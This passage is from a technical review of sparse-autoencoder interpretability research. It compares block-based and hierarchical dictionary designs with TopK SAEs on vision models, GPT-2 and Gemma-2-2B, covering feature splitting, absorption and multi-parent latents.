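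This is good evidence that features in this vision model come in small groups of dimensions, but the groups don't have to be manifolds. A block could also save bits by holding separate features that often occur together. In artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that merged up to three one-dimensional features. The best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. That could mean the features found later have fewer dimensions, or that wider dictionaries divide large features among smaller blocks.

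We can apply the same method to the GPT-2 results at the lower prediction score. Specifying 20 of 2,048 groups takes 159 bits, compared with 300 bits for 30 of 12,288 single latents. But the groups require 120 numbers instead of 30. At four bits per number, the totals are 639 bits for the groups and 420 for the single latents. The groups give a shorter description only if each number takes less than about 1.6 bits.

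Smaller groups also fell short of TopK: groups of two scored 98.2% with 60 active latents, while TopK scored 98.7% with 30. This comparison matches effects on predictions instead of reconstruction error, and better training might improve the groups. But so far, the saving that Fel and colleagues found in a vision model has not clearly appeared in a language model.

### Blocks that still split

Blocks can split a feature even when one block is large enough to hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained dictionaries of 128, 256 and 512 blocks on their artificial mixture of 128 straight and curved features. Each block had three dimensions, enough to hold any one of the features. Some features still needed two blocks in every dictionary, including the one with as many blocks as features.

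In ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, every feature fit into a single block in at least one run, so no feature needs two blocks and the splits come from training. When a feature does split, its two blocks have nearly perpendicular directions, so they capture different dimensions of the same shape rather than covering different regions of it as tiles do.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time. They grew more alike at first, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suspect that each block learns most from the examples on which it fires, which reinforces the differences between them. After the split, each block covers variation that the other misses, so training creates no pressure to remove either.

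Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse. Each vector contained four features, and raising the number of active blocks allowed from four to eight made every feature split. The extra blocks let two blocks share a feature that needs only one, whereas in ordinary SAEs a shortage of active latents encourages splitting.

The researchers reduced the problem with a rule called Tournament Top-K. When two blocks have overlapping directions, only the one that responds more strongly to a vector may fire on it. If the overlap grows large enough, the block that has been stronger more often keeps the feature permanently. With this rule, the share of manifolds that a block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%. The researchers also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match them to features of matching dimension.

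In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features still spread over several blocks. Blocks can split known manifolds purely because of how training went, so the splitting that remains in real models is poor evidence for separate features.

### Latents with several parents

A combined latent such as "the" in physics should have two parents, one for the word and one for the subject. A tree can't represent this because it gives each latent only one parent. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) let a latent have zero, one or several parents. They accept a set of parents only if the parents usually fire with the child, their combined contributions resemble the child's, and the child still adds something to the reconstruction.

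Their method then uses these links to undo absorption. If an "ab" latent has absorbed the "a" direction, the method moves that part back to the general latent and leaves only the "ab" part in the specific one. The reconstruction stays the same. Applying this step once to a fully trained SAE reduced absorption from 42% to 28% and changed the variance explained by less than 0.01 percentage points. This means that much of the absorption was one of several equally good ways to write the same vectors.

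The full method repeats the search for parents and the correction several times during training. On Gemma-2-2B, the final SAE had 30,720 latents and an absorption score of 9%, compared with 51% for an ordinary SAE with similar sparsity. Both SAEs explained 67% of the variance. About 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children, 12% had only children, 18% had one parent and 5% had several.

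One latent for "appellant" in court cases has three parents: one for expressions about appeals, one for forms of the word "appeal" and one for parties to a lawsuit. It fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents fired. Together, the parents accounted for 55% of its contribution, and the best single parent accounted for 25%. This latent looks largely like a combination of its parents, though Shen and colleagues chose it because it was easy to interpret.

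Few latents have several parents, which seems to count against the idea that most latents are combinations. But the method requires parents to fire with their children, and absorption stops them from doing so. The number of latents with several parents rose from 782 to 1,670 as the method corrected more absorption, so some combinations may remain hidden. The 65% of latents without any links could be separate features or tiles, because neighbouring tiles are not each other's parents. Each latent still has a single direction, and Shen and colleagues did not compare different widths in these experiments.

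### Comparisons nobody has made

None of these studies tested whether a new design finds rarer features at the same width. A new design should find them if combinations or tiles were using up latents in the old one. One way to check is to use Templeton and colleagues' test of how common a concept must be to get a latent. Less absorption with the same reconstruction doesn't show that a design finds rarer features, because the freed latents could represent anything.

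Fel and colleagues ran the closest test on specific categories. They looked for the single unit that best detects each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Blocks did better than single latents at every sparsity level. Larger units can therefore still detect fairly specific categories, but ImageNet has many examples of each category, so the test doesn't cover rare ones.

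If splitting reflects a vast number of discrete features, larger units should save little on families of unrelated facts. Dalili and Mahdavi's ten families include countries and US cities as well as weekdays and months, but their main results are averages over all ten. Each family has only 4 to 16 members, and the tests measure which member a text mentions, not which facts the model knows about it. None of these studies compared the number of units needed for a family of unrelated facts with the number needed for a continuous quantity, such as temperature, at the same error.
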